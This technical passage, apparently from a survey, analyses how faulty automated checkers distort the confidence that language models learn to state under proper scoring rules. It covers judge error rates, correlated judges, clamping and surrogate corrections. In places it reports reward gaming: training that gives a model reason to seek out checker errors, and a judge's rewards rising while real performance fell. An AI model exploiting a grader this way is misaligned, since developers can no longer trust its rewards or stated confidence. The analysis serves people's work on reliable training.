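Amatya and colleagues' audit of VeriScore points in the other direction. Two of the researchers labelled the 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Where the two agreed, VeriScore was right on 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. In biographies by the untrained model in that study, VeriScore accepted about 43% of claims. If the audit's percentages held there, VeriScore would have accepted about 3% of the false claims (f+ of 0.03) and rejected about 32% of the true ones (f- of 0.32).

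The two studies measured different things. Amatya and colleagues' annotators judged each claim only by the evidence the search had found, so rejecting a true claim counted as correct if none of that evidence supported it. Their percentages also leave out claims on which the annotators disagreed, which are probably harder. A developer who wants to know which way a checker errs therefore has to test it with the same judging model, source of evidence and type of claim that the training will use.

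### Which claims fare worst

Many of these errors are claim-dependent. For example, claims about obscure subjects are harder to check because there is less evidence to find. *LLMPEDIA* (2026) reports an audit of 20,092 claims from an encyclopedia written by language models. The share of claims that the audit confirmed fell from 94% to 56% as the subjects moved further from the well-known ones at the start. The share it found false stayed below 2%, and the rest were unverifiable. Some of the unverifiable claims may be false, so these results do not establish the paper's conclusion that the model was not asserting more falsehoods about obscure subjects. If a checker counts unverifiable claims as incorrect, it falsely rejects the true ones.

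Godbole and Jia found that checkers also rely heavily on words shared between the claim and the document. In summaries and long answers, they caught only about half of the unsupported claims that copied most of their wording from the document. They were also more likely to reject supported claims that paraphrased it heavily. If a checker reads a long document in pieces, it is also more likely to reject a supported claim that combines facts from distant parts, because no single piece supports the whole claim.

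In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models judge one another's answers without access to the correct ones. The judges reliably recognised correct answers to easy problems but rejected many correct answers to hard ones. According to Gupta and Joshi, the judges in this study rejected 49.0% of correct answers on the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% on the easiest. The judges tended to solve the problem themselves and compare answers, and on hard problems their own solutions were often wrong.

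Readers most need a model's confidence reports on obscure and difficult claims, where the labels are also least reliable.

### Why adding judges helps so little

An obvious remedy is to take a majority vote of several checkers, which works well if they make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The majority verdict of 100 human annotators served as the correct answer.

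The value of a panel depends on how strongly its members' errors correlate. If k judges have an average correlation of φ between their errors, the panel is worth about

k / (1 + (k - 1)φ)

independent votes. Kohli measured φ = 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9/4.13, or about 2.2 votes. Even an unlimited number of judges with the same correlation would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel of nine model judges was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single judge on 71.8%. A panel with the same individual error rates but independent errors would have reached about 94%. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Choosing models from different companies made little difference, and asking them to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

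People also disagreed on some of these pairs. But the panel was worth only 2.7 votes even on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of the annotators gave the same answer. Kohli did not test judges that search for evidence, which might make more varied mistakes if they consult different sources. *GauntletScore* (2026) describes a checker that splits each claim into parts and has more than one reader assess each part. This checker matched the best published checkers on the benchmark that Godbole and Jia used.

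Asking the same question several times may not average out a checker's errors, because its errors can be correlated. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of eight attempts at each problem, in which a rule-based checker's failures on attempts at the same problem had a correlation of 0.53, although the problem's difficulty may explain part of this.

### When the model being checked changes

A checker's error rates also depend on which model wrote the text it checks. In Zhou and colleagues' study, Qwen2.5-72B wrongly accepted 32% of the incorrect mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but 83% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Stronger models' errors are harder to spot because these models more often make one early mistake and reason consistently from it, whereas weaker models often contradict themselves or make other visible slips. Across the study, judges recognised correct solutions by stronger models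 only slightly more often, which did not make up for the errors they missed.

This comparison involved two different models, not one model at the start and end of training. It also concerned mathematics without reference answers, and a fact-checker that retrieves outside evidence may be harder to mislead with fluent text. Still, the comparison suggests that error rates measured before training may no longer hold by the end.

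Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which a weak judge graded medical answers against a list of criteria during training. As training went on, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers did not meet rose from 39% to 65%. A stronger judge showed no such trend.

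## What a scoring rule elicits when the labels are wrong

When the checker label z replaces the truth y in the scoring formula, the rule is still proper, but for the event that the checker accepts the claim. A model therefore earns the highest average reward by reporting the probability that the checker will accept its claim.

### The best report under a faulty checker

Suppose first that the checker's errors depend only on whether a claim is true. The checker can accept a claim in two ways. Either the claim is true and the checker does not wrongly reject it, which has probability p(1 - f-), or the claim is false and the checker wrongly accepts it, which has probability (1 - p)f+. The acceptance probability is the sum of the two:

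a = p(1 - f-) + (1 - p)f+

a = f+ + (1 - f+ - f-)p

a = f+ + Jp

With z in place of y, the expected Brier reward is

E(q) = -(q - a)² - a(1 - a)

This is the earlier formula with a in place of p, so the best report is now a. The same holds for the logarithmic score and every other strictly proper rule. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) derives the same equation for machine learning in general and lets both error rates vary from one example to the next.

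Take the checker with f+ = 0.2 and f- = 0.1, so that J = 0.7. A model that believes a claim with probability 0.1 does best by reporting 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.27. Beliefs of 0.5 and 0.9 become reports of 0.55 and 0.83. The report equals the belief only when p = f+ + Jp, which gives

p = f+/(f+ + f-)

or about 0.67 here. The best report overstates beliefs below that point and understates beliefs above it. Even a model that is certain a claim is false should write 0.2, and one that is certain it is true should write 0.9.

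The table shows the formula's results for the checkers whose error rates appeared in the previous section, assuming their errors depend only on the true label.

| Checker | f+ | f- | Report at belief 0.1 | Report at belief 0.5 | Report at belief 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Rule-based checker, mathematics | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.81 |
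| Language-model judge, mathematics | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, mathematics | 0.02 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4-turbo, answers to experts' questions | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.66 |

With GPT-4-turbo as the checker, a model should report about 0.5 for a claim it thinks almost certainly false and about two thirds for one it thinks almost certainly true.

An evaluation that uses the same checker will not reveal the distortion. In the biography example, the model has a belief of 0.95 in sixty of the hundred claims and 0.45 in the other forty. The checker accepts about 86.5% of the first group and 51.5% of the second. Against the checker's labels, a model that reports 0.865 and 0.515 has an expected calibration error of zero, and an honest model has an error of 0.077. Against the truth, the honest model has an error of zero and the other model has an error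 of 0.077. The LoVeC calibration results measure agreement with GPT-4o's grades rather than with the truth.

### Rankings, thresholds and the choice of answer

Despite this distortion, a rises with p as long as J is positive, so the model still gives higher numbers to the claims it believes more strongly. A reader with time to check only ten sentences can check the ten with the lowest reports, which are the same ten as under honest reporting.

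The model also keeps its incentive to give the likeliest answer. Damani and colleagues prove their result about RLCR for any binary signal of correctness, so it covers checker labels too. With z in both terms of the reward, the expected payoff of an answer, reported with confidence a, is

a - a(1 - a) = a²

Since a rises with p, the answer most likely to be accepted is also the most likely to be true. The errors even weaken the incentive to give a surely wrong answer. When the labels are accurate and the reward is correctness plus the logarithmic score, an honest attempt beats a surely wrong answer only if its chance of being right exceeds about 0.65. With the example checker, that threshold falls to about 0.2, because a wrong answer is no longer certain to be rejected.

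Cut-offs are more fragile. A reader who trusts every claim reported above 0.5 would accept the forty claims with a belief of 0.45, because the model now reports 0.515 for them. A cut-off of 0.5 still works if the two error rates are equal. With a shared rate h below one half, the report is a = h + (1 - 2h)p, which exceeds 0.5 exactly when the belief p does, even if h differs from claim to claim. Menon and colleagues tested this on artificial data, where labels were wrong up to half the time near the boundary between two classes. They estimated the probability of each noisy label from 5,000 examples, and cutting these estimates at one half gave the correct class 99.46% of the time. They also prove that no other cut-off has this guarantee. A belief of 0.9 becomes a report of 0.86 if h is 0.05 and 0.66 if h is 0.3, so a reader who wants claims that are at least 90% likely needs to know h for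 each claim.

The ranking can fail as well when errors are claim-dependent. Suppose a checker has f+ = 0.2 and f- = 0.05 for claims about famous people, but f+ = 0.05 and f- = 0.5 for claims about obscure ones, because it often finds no evidence for them. The model believes a claim about a famous chemist with probability 0.6 and a claim about the botanist with probability 0.9. The acceptance probabilities are

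famous: 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.65

obscure: 0.05 + 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.46 (to two decimals)

The model now gives the lower number to the claim it believes more strongly. The score a² is also highest for the answer the checker is most likely to accept, rather than the one most likely to be true, which gives the model a reason to look for the checker's errors.

Menon and colleagues prove that claim-dependent errors preserve the ranking if the error rates depend only on how likely the claim is to be true, peak when it is about as likely to be true as false, and fall towards both extremes. The false-rejection rate minus the false-acceptance rate must also never rise as the claim becomes more likely. These conditions plausibly describe people who make mistakes mainly on borderline cases. They are a worse fit for automated fact-checkers, whose errors also depend on how obscure the subject is and how closely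 the wording matches a document. Two claims to which the model assigns the same probability can differ in both.

### Clamping under the logarithmic score

How much a model can gain by misreporting its confidence depends on the scoring rule. Suppose the checker gets 5% of both true and false claims wrong, and the model believes a claim with probability 0.999. The report that maximizes expected reward is about 0.949. Compared with that, an honest report of 0.999 lowers the expected Brier reward by only 0.0025, but it lowers the expected logarithmic reward by 0.15. The logarithmic penalty for a confident error is so large that a few wrong labels largely determine the average reward.

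Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, show that a very crude adjustment can therefore beat honest reporting. They imagine a long series of yes-or-no questions whose true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each label is wrong with the same probability h, whatever the question. One forecaster reports the true probabilities. Another clamps them to an interval from t to 1 - t, which means reporting t for anything lower and 1 - t for anything higher. Stated as penalties, so that lower is better, their average logarithmic scores are

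honest: 1/2 + h

clamped: 1/2 + h - t(1 + 2h) - ln(1 - t)

The second is smallest at

t = 2h/(1 + 2h)

and the clamped forecaster then beats the honest one by 2h - ln(1 + 2h), which is positive for every h above zero. The best clamp has a simple interpretation. It is the point at which t equals the average chance of a "yes" label among the questions that the forecaster has raised to t.

With h = 0.05, the best interval runs from about 0.09 to 0.91. The honest forecaster has an average penalty of 0.550 and the clamped one 0.545. A forecaster who reports a = 0.05 + 0.9p on every question averages 0.543, so clamping alone captures about two thirds of the possible gain. These differences are small partly because the example contains few near-certain questions. A language model that writes mostly well-known facts has many beliefs close to 1 and would gain more from clamping.

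An error rate of 5% is realistic for forecasting questions. Paleka and colleagues cite a study in which a program searched the web for the outcomes and got 1% to 5% of them wrong. They also note that the betting platform Polymarket has repeatedly settled questions incorrectly.

### Which probability should a report express?

By the definition used so far, a model that reports 0.83 when its belief is 0.9 is not honest. But 0.83 is its truthful estimate of how likely the checker is to accept the claim, and its reward depends on that acceptance. The model has neither hidden its estimate nor estimated badly. If the checker's errors depend only on whether the claim is true, a reader who knows the two error rates can recover the belief exactly, as (0.83 - 0.2)/0.7 = 0.9. A developer can build the same correction into the score, as the next section explains.

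But the reader of the biography has probably never heard of the checker. They take the 0.83 in "studied in Leipzig (0.83)" as the chance that the botanist studied there. There may be no checker once the model is in use, and then "Will the checker accept this?" has no answer. Replacing the checker also changes the report. In the table, the same belief of 0.9 leads to a report of 0.81 under one checker and 0.55 under another.

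The conflict is much greater when the checker's errors depend on the claim. Suppose the checker relies on an encyclopedia that misprints the botanist's birth year as 1812, and the model has good evidence for 1821. For the claim "born in 1812", p may be 0.03 while a is close to 1. A report of 0.99 would forecast the checker's label very well but badly mislead the reader.

For factual claims, the reader's question should therefore decide what counts as honest, since the numbers are meant to show which sentences to doubt. The other reading still helps find the cause of a bad report. A model that reports *a* may already know how likely its claim is to be true. In that case, more knowledge will not help, and the developer has to change the labels or the score.

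### Contested claims

This argument assumes that the claim is either true or false. For a contested description such as "the founder of modern moss taxonomy", p has no clear meaning, but we can still define the share of informed people who would accept it. A probability of acceptance may then be the most a model can honestly report, provided it is clear whose acceptance the number describes.

*Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when training labels hide disagreement among annotators. Datasets usually keep only the majority's label. If 70% of annotators accept a claim, the majority label is "correct" every time, so a report of 1 scores best under a proper scoring rule. If the label instead comes from one annotator chosen at random, it is "correct" 70% of the time, and the best report is 0.7.

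Their simplest experiment used artificial data in three clusters. Annotators agreed about two of the clusters and split 70 to 30 over the middle one. The researchers trained a small neural network on majority labels, then adjusted its confidence with temperature scaling, a standard method that makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme by changing a single number. Fitting this number to majority labels reduced the calibration error against those labels from 3.25% to 1.11%, but the error against labels drawn at random from the annotators rose from 6.26% to 9.64%. Two other standard adjustments also lowered the first error and raised the second. The remaining error was concentrated in the middle cluster.

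Tao and colleagues also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that this kind of miscalibration does not shrink, and generally grows, as annotators disagree more. They ran tests on four established datasets. Two had labels from many real annotators, including one about whether one sentence follows from another, and two had labels simulated from how doctors confuse skin conditions. Fitting a more flexible adjustment to the full spread of labels reduced the error against randomly drawn labels by 55% to 87%, compared with temperature scaling fitted to majority labels. In a simpler version of the method, a single random annotation per example worked as well as the full spread, so fitting confidence to the share of annotators who choose each label need not require more labels than fitting it to majority votes.

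These results support reporting a probability of acceptance on contested claims, but not the acceptance probability of an arbitrary checker. A model judge that always accepts "founder of modern moss taxonomy" has a = 1 for the claim even if botanists are evenly split. A scoring rule elicits the botanists' split only if the label comes from a randomly chosen botanist, or from something that reproduces the variety of their views.

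Tao and colleagues treat disagreement as part of the subject matter, which is not always right. In the DeepFact study, specialists working alone often mislabelled verifiable claims. A model trained on one random specialist's label would have learned to report how often specialists make that error, but readers wanted to know whether the claim was true. Developers therefore have to separate contested claims from difficult ones before choosing what the labels should represent.

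### Why results on accuracy do not carry over

Several studies found that models can learn to answer correctly from surprisingly unreliable rewards. In the mathematical model of Rad and colleagues, the average advantage of a correct answer over a wrong one is proportional to J, after allowing for the spread of the rewards, so random errors mostly slow training. At J = 0.5, the model needs roughly twice as many steps to make the same progress.

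Their experiments broadly agree. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model started at about 12.8% accuracy on held-out programming problems and reached 20.8% after two passes through the training data with correct rewards. With the example checker's error rates (f+ = 0.2 and f- = 0.1, so J = 0.7), it reached 18.6%, or 73% of that improvement. The type of error also mattered. At J = 0.3, the model reached 16.0% with a checker whose only errors were rejecting correct programs, and 14.6% with one whose only errors were accepting wrong programs. The runs were too short to show whether noisy training would eventually catch up with clean training.

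Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found even smaller losses. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 Python problems and, with a set probability, reversed the test results for a whole group of answers to the same problem. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the average score stayed within one percentage point of the clean run's 89.0%, and at 30% it was 2.0 points lower. They used only 90 test problems and a few runs at each setting, so the true loss at 20% could plausibly be nearly three points.

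Reversing a whole group is also an unusually mild error. It reverses every comparison within the group, so the average signal shrinks by a factor of 1 - 2h but keeps its direction. When Plesner and colleagues reversed the results of individual answers 10% of the time, the best score was 86.4%, compared with 89.1% for whole groups and 90.0% without noise. Replacing the tests with a 4-billion-parameter model judge reduced the best score to 70.4%. That run peaked early, and the judge's rewards kept rising while performance on the real tests fell. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the best score was 87.1%.

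The random errors in these experiments were also new each time the model attempted a problem, whereas a wrong reference answer produces the same error every time. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, showed that earlier reports of successful training on entirely wrong mathematics answers had used data in which at least 16% of the "wrong" answers were right. After removing these, they found that accuracy fell by 1.5% when a tenth of the reference answers were wrong and by 9.8% when all were. They also corrected 372 of 600 examples in a dataset for translating questions into database queries. Training on the original examples gave 5% to 12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones. The formula explains why such errors do more than slow learning. On a question with a wrong reference answer, the checker rejects the correct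 answer, so J for that question is zero or negative even if the average J is high.

Calibration is harder to protect than accuracy, even when the errors are purely random. A model can learn to answer correctly as long as correct answers earn more on average than wrong ones. Plesner and colleagues calculate that an answer with a true test score of r earns h + (1 - 2h)r on average, which has the same form as the equation for a. Better answers therefore earn more whenever this line has a positive slope, and more training can make up for a shallow one. But the model learns to state the value on the line as its confidence, so more training also brings that confidence closer to a. Under the example checker, a model that answered every question correctly, and knew it, would still do best by stating 0.9.

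The training algorithm can also distort stated confidence. Most of these studies use GRPO, a version of the group comparison described earlier. In its standard form, GRPO takes the difference between each output's reward and the group average, then divides it by the group's standard deviation. For right-or-wrong rewards, the division changes the size of an update but still favours the better answer. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) shows that the division pushes stated probabilities towards overconfidence when the outcome is random.

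Suppose the checker accepts a claim with probability a = 0.83, and a group contains two reports on that claim, 0.8 and 0.9. The average Brier reward is higher for 0.8. If the checker accepts the claim, 0.9 scores higher by 0.03, and if it rejects the claim, 0.8 scores higher by 0.17. Dividing by the group's standard deviation makes these two differences equally large, so training favours the report that scores higher more often, which is 0.9.

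With larger groups, the effect depends on which reports the model currently produces. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains language models to forecast events, proves that the division can make the favoured probabilities either more or less extreme, and leaves it out for that reason. Damani and colleagues also left it out of RLCR. Without the division, the update again favours a, which the checker's errors can still make different from p.

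## Correcting the score for known checker errors

A developer who knows how often the checker errs can correct the scoring rule so that honest reporting again gets the highest score on average. Liu and Chen call the corrected rule a surrogate scoring rule. It uses only the checker's label, but on average it gives a report the same score the report would have received against the truth.

### The corrected payments

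Take any proper scoring rule, and write S(q, 1) for the reward that a report q earns on a true claim and S(q, 0) for the reward it earns on a false one. The surrogate rule pays

if the checker accepts: [(1 - f+)S(q, 1) - f- S(q, 0)] / J

if the checker rejects: [(1 - f-)S(q, 0) - f+ S(q, 1)] / J

To see why this works, take a true claim. The checker accepts it with probability 1 - f- and rejects it with probability f-. In the average payment, S(q, 0) appears once with the factor -(1 - f-)f- and once with f-(1 - f-), so it cancels. The factor on S(q, 1) is

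[(1 - f-)(1 - f+) - f- f+] / J = (1 - f+ - f-) / J = 1

The average corrected score for a true claim is therefore S(q, 1). The same steps give S(q, 0) for a false claim, which the checker accepts with probability f+. For a model with belief p, the expected score is then pS(q, 1) + (1 - p)S(q, 0), the same as with perfect labels, so its best report is p.

With the example checker (f+ = 0.2, f- = 0.1, J = 0.7), suppose the model reports 0.9. Its Brier reward would be -0.01 if the claim is true and -0.81 if it is false. The corrected payments are

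accepted: (-0.8 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81) / 0.7 = 0.104

rejected: (-0.9 × 0.81 + 0.2 × 0.01) / 0.7 = -1.039

The checker accepts a true claim 90% of the time, which gives a reward of 0.104, and rejects it otherwise, which gives -1.039, so the average reward is -0.01. It accepts a false claim 20% of the time, so the average reward for a false claim is -0.81. An ordinary Brier reward is never positive, but here the reward for an accepted claim is slightly positive to make up for the times the checker rejects a true one.

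There is a shorter way to write the same rule. Replace the checker's label z with a corrected label

v = (z - f+) / J

which is 1.14 for an accepted claim and -0.29 for a rejected one. It averages 1 over true claims and 0 over false ones, so it can stand in for y wherever y appears without being squared. The RLCR reward, y - (q - y)², equals 2qy - q² because y² = y, and its corrected form is 2qv - q². With an honest report this averages p², so the model again does best by giving the answer most likely to be true.

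To convert the finished model's reports with (q - f+)/J, the developer needs the same error rates but can revise them later without retraining the model.

### The cost in noise

The corrected scores for acceptance and rejection differ by [S(q, 1) - S(q, 0)]/J. A less informative checker has a smaller J, which makes this difference larger. Liu and Chen's formula for the variance has J² in the denominator.

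Suppose the model's belief in every claim is 0.7. Reporting 0.7 then earns 0.04 more on average than reporting 0.9. The last column of the table gives the number of training claims needed for this advantage to reach twice its standard error.

| Checker | J | v if accepted | v if rejected | Claims needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 84 |
| Example above | 0.70 | 1.14 | -0.29 | 175 |
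| AceMath-7B-RM, mathematics | 0.59 | 1.66 | -0.03 | 282 |
| Language-model judge, mathematics | 0.50 | 1.32 | -0.68 | 342 |
| GPT-4-turbo, answers to experts' questions | 0.21 | 2.52 | -2.24 | 2,143 |

The correction increases variance most, proportionally, for claims the model is nearly certain about. When the model believes claims with probability 0.99, their true labels are almost always the same, so a reward based on those labels hardly varies. The example checker still rejects about a tenth of these claims, and the variance of the corrected label is about 20 times that of the true label.

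The logarithmic score makes this worse. At a report of 0.999, the corrected payment is 0.99 on acceptance and -8.88 on rejection, and both amounts grow in size without limit as the report approaches 1. A developer correcting the logarithmic score therefore has to cap the confidence a model may state.

### Noisy labels and unbiased stand-ins

The formula comes from machine learning. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues proved it for any bounded measure of error in *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013). They used it to train classifiers on data whose labels had flipped at known rates. Their bound on the classifier's error loosens in proportion to 1/J. In one test on artificial data, their methods classified over 88% of examples correctly even though 40% of the training labels were wrong.

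Liu and Chen turned the formula into a rule for paying forecasters. *Replication Markets* (Liu, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) describes a practical use in a project that asked people to forecast which findings from some 3,000 social-science publications would hold up when repeated. Other teams would repeat only about 250 studies, so most forecasts would never be checked against a true outcome. The project scored forecasts with a surrogate rule that took its noisy labels from other participants. A later section examines this source of labels.

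Proxy scoring rules, which Witkowski and colleagues introduced in 2017, put a stand-in for the truth into an ordinary scoring rule without correcting for its errors. This works if the stand-in is unbiased, meaning that it averages p over claims that have probability p of being true. For a reported confidence q and a stand-in t, the Brier reward -(q - t)² is highest on average when q equals the average of t, which is p if t is unbiased. As *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) explains, Witkowski and colleagues recommended the mean of many people's forecasts, pushed further from one half, because it was close to unbiased in their data.

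A raw checker label is biased, since its average is a = f+ + Jp rather than p. A surrogate rule converts it into an unbiased corrected label v, but this requires knowing the error rates, which must be the same for every claim.

### Measuring the error rates

The simplest way to estimate f+ and f- is to have experts label a sample of claims and count the checker's mistakes. The number of false claims in the sample usually limits the precision. If three quarters of claims are true, 400 expert labels yield about 100 false claims. If the measured f+ is 0.2, the true value could then easily be anywhere between 0.12 and 0.28.

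El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove a rule for the sample size. To keep the relative error in J below δ, except with probability η, it is enough to label

2 ln(4/η) / (δ²J²)

true claims and as many false ones. Halving J therefore quadruples the labels needed. For two checkers of grade-school mathematics, they used 747 correct and 747 incorrect answers, which guarantees J to within 23.5% for one checker and 18.4% for the other. These guarantees are cautious, and the usual formula for sampling error gives ranges less than half as wide.

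The incorrect answers used to measure f+ were made by changing numbers in correct ones. A checker may catch such changes more easily than a model's own mistakes, in which case the measured f+ would be too low. The rates can also drift as the model changes. Gupta and Joshi describe tracking f- during training by sending about a tenth of the checker's rejections to a small second model, but that model's mistakes then affect the estimate.

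Agreement between checkers offers a way to estimate the rates without any expert labels. Suppose three checkers have the same error rates, and their errors are independent once we know whether a claim is true. Let b be the share of claims that are true. Then the shares of claims that one given checker accepts, that two given checkers both accept, and that all three accept are

m1 = b(1 - f-) + (1 - b)f+

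m2 = b(1 - f-)² + (1 - b)(f+)²

m3 = b(1 - f-)³ + (1 - b)(f+)³

The developer can count the left-hand sides and solve for the three unknowns. The sum of the two acceptance rates, (1 - f-) + f+, is

s = (m3 - m1m2) / (m2 - m1²)

and their product is s × m1 - m2. Three checkers like the one in the example, applied to the hundred biography claims, would give m1 = 0.725, m2 = 0.6175 and m3 = 0.54875 on average. Then s = 1.1 and the product is 0.18, so the two acceptance rates are 0.9 and 0.2, as they should be.

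The equations do not determine which rate belongs to the true claims. The same counts would arise if a quarter of the claims were true and the checkers accepted 20% of true claims and 90% of false ones. Liu and Chen show that knowing whether more than half of the claims are true is enough to resolve this ambiguity. Knowing that the checkers are better than chance is also enough. If the assumptions hold, checkers beyond the third add no new information. When the checkers differ from one another, Liu and Chen draw them at random from a large pool and estimate the pool's average rates.

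The main weakness of this method is its assumption that the checkers err independently. If three checkers always gave the same verdict, m1, m2 and m3 would all be 0.725. The equations would then return acceptance rates of 1 and 0, which are those of a flawless checker, even if all three were copies of one faulty checker.

Partial dependence causes a milder form of the same mistake. Kohli measured an average correlation of about 0.4 between the errors of nine model judges. Suppose the three example checkers give a shared verdict on 40% of claims and independent ones on the rest, which produces that correlation among both true and false claims. The equations then return f+ = 0.10 and f- = 0.06, although the real rates are 0.2 and 0.1. The estimates are too low because the method counts shared mistakes as signs of accuracy.

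Natarajan and colleagues chose the error rates by trying several values and keeping those that worked best in cross-validation, a test on examples held back from training. This method would fail for a confidence reward if only checker labels were available for the test, because uncorrected reports predict those labels best.

### When the assumed rates are wrong

With wrong rates in the formula, the model's best report is the average of the miscalculated v:

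q = (a - assumed f+) / assumed J

or the nearest end of the scale if this falls below 0 or above 1. The table shows the effect for the example checker, whose real f+ is 0.2. The developer has f- right in every column.

| Belief | No correction | f+ taken as 0.2 | f+ taken as 0.1 | f+ taken as 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.88 |

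Setting f+ to 0.1 in the correction removes some of the distortion at the extremes, but at a belief of 0.5 the report is 0.56, slightly worse than the 0.55 without correction. Two errors partly offset each other in the uncorrected report at that belief, and the faulty correction removes more of one than of the other.

Overestimating f+ causes a different problem, in which claims with different probabilities get the same report. If the developer assumes f+ is 0.3, the best report is 0 for every claim with a belief below about 0.14, and a reader cannot recover the differences between those claims.

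### What training for accuracy has shown

Most experiments with this correction concern right-or-wrong rewards for answers. The correction matters because random checker errors may limit a model's final accuracy as well as slow its learning. In *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, small Qwen models trained on grade-school mathematics with artificial checker errors performed worse than models trained on correct rewards, even with many more sampled answers per question. El Mansouri and colleagues also prove that noisy training settles at a lower accuracy when it includes a penalty for drifting from the original model, as many training methods do.

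They replaced the checker's label with v and trained several small models. With artificial error rates of f+ = 0.3 and f- = 0.4, a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 62.2% accuracy without the correction and 68.3% with it. Training on correct rewards gave 74.3%. With AceMath-7B-RM as the checker and estimated error rates, the correction raised a small Llama model's accuracy from 52.5% to 59.2% and the Qwen model's from 70.9% to 73.2%. On programming problems, the Llama model gained 0.1 points and the Qwen model gained 1.5.

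These gains are hard to interpret. In most of the runs, the training algorithm subtracted the group's average reward and did not divide by the standard deviation. The subtraction removes the constant in v, so the correction only multiplies the reward signal by 1/J. A developer could get much the same effect by weakening the penalty for drift. In one case, the small Llama model reached 71.0% with corrected noisy rewards and 65.7% with clean ones. The correction can at best reproduce clean rewards on average, so the stronger signal itself probably helped. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction may act as regularization.

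If the algorithm divides by the standard deviation, the correction cancels out unless the developer also corrects the divisor. El Mansouri and colleagues ran the version in which it cancels, and in one comparison it reached 72.8%, compared with 76.5% for ordinary training. The two procedures are mathematically the same, so runs may differ by nearly four points by chance, which is more than several of the reported gains.

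With a confidence reward, subtracting a group average does not undo the correction, because the report multiplies the corrected label in 2qv - q². The best report therefore moves from a to p. This makes accurate estimates of the checker's error rates much more important for training confidence than for training accuracy. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that wrong estimates only rescale the update when the reward is right-or-wrong, but in the table above they change the confidence the model learns to state.

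### When errors follow the claim

The proof of the surrogate rule assumes that f+ and f- are the same for every claim. They differed in the earlier example of a famous chemist and an obscure botanist, where the model believed the two claims with probabilities 0.6 and 0.9, but the checker accepted them with probabilities 0.65 and 0.455.

Suppose half of the true claims and half of the false ones concern famous people. The average rates are then f+ = 0.125 and f- = 0.275. With a correction based on these averages, the best reports are 0.875 for the chemist and 0.55 for the botanist. The order is still wrong, and the gap is wider. No single pair of rates can fix the order, because the correction stretches and shifts all acceptance probabilities in the same way.

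Using separate error rates for famous and obscure people would restore both beliefs exactly. But the developer would need to know in advance which features of a claim affect the checker, and collect enough expert labels for each group. The corrected rewards are also noisier for the obscure group, because J is only 0.45.

Wrong reference answers are harder to correct for, since each error is specific to one question. Zhu and Kang trained a mathematics model on problems where half of the reference answers were mistakes that the same model had made earlier. They tested forward correction, which needs only the false-rejection rate, and gave it the true noise rates. Neither this nor any of four other improved training algorithms consistently beat ordinary training, and all five remained 3.1 to 7.3 points below training on correct answers.

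The result was similar with real mistakes by human annotators. Zhu and Kang trained models to write database queries, using a dataset with many faulty examples. Models trained with forward correction were 5.1% to 16.3% less accurate than those trained on the repaired dataset, and one model did significantly worse with forward correction than with no correction.

The training records suggest why. When every reference answer was one of the model's own mistakes, the model earned 149% more reward on average than when it trained on correct answers, because it was already inclined to give those wrong answers. A correction based on average error rates changes the size of the reward for repeating such a mistake, but the reward stays positive.

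The same would happen to stated confidence. The example checker almost always accepts the misprinted claim "born in 1812", so under the corrected Brier reward for that checker, an honest report of 0.03 earns -1.08 and a report of 1 earns 0.14.

Forward correction can work when the errors are more regular. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a checker rejected correct answers because of their format, and the correction raised a score from 20.4 to 31.2. In the same study, the gains with real checkers were only 1.2 to 2.8 points. In their survey, Gupta and Joshi found no test of either kind of correction against false acceptances that a model can learn to trigger.

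### Checkers that state their own uncertainty

A checker that returns only "correct" or "incorrect" gives no measure of its confidence. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) instead uses a model with about 26 billion parameters that reads a problem and a proposed solution, without the reference answer, and outputs a probability that the final answer is correct. Agnihotri and Kapoor present the options "correct" and "incorrect" in both orders and average the two results, because such models tend to favour an option for its position. They then adjust the probabilities with a two-parameter formula, fitted once to 1,024 labelled answers from other models.

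They used this probability as the reward for training Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics problems. Accuracy on a standard test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, about the same as training with the answer key (76.9%). Random rewards gave 72.8%. On the answers the model produced during training, the checker's calibration error was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a judge built on the same underlying model that read its probabilities in the usual way. But training with that judge also raised accuracy, to 75.5%, and the difference between 75.5% and 76.8% is within the noise of the evaluation.

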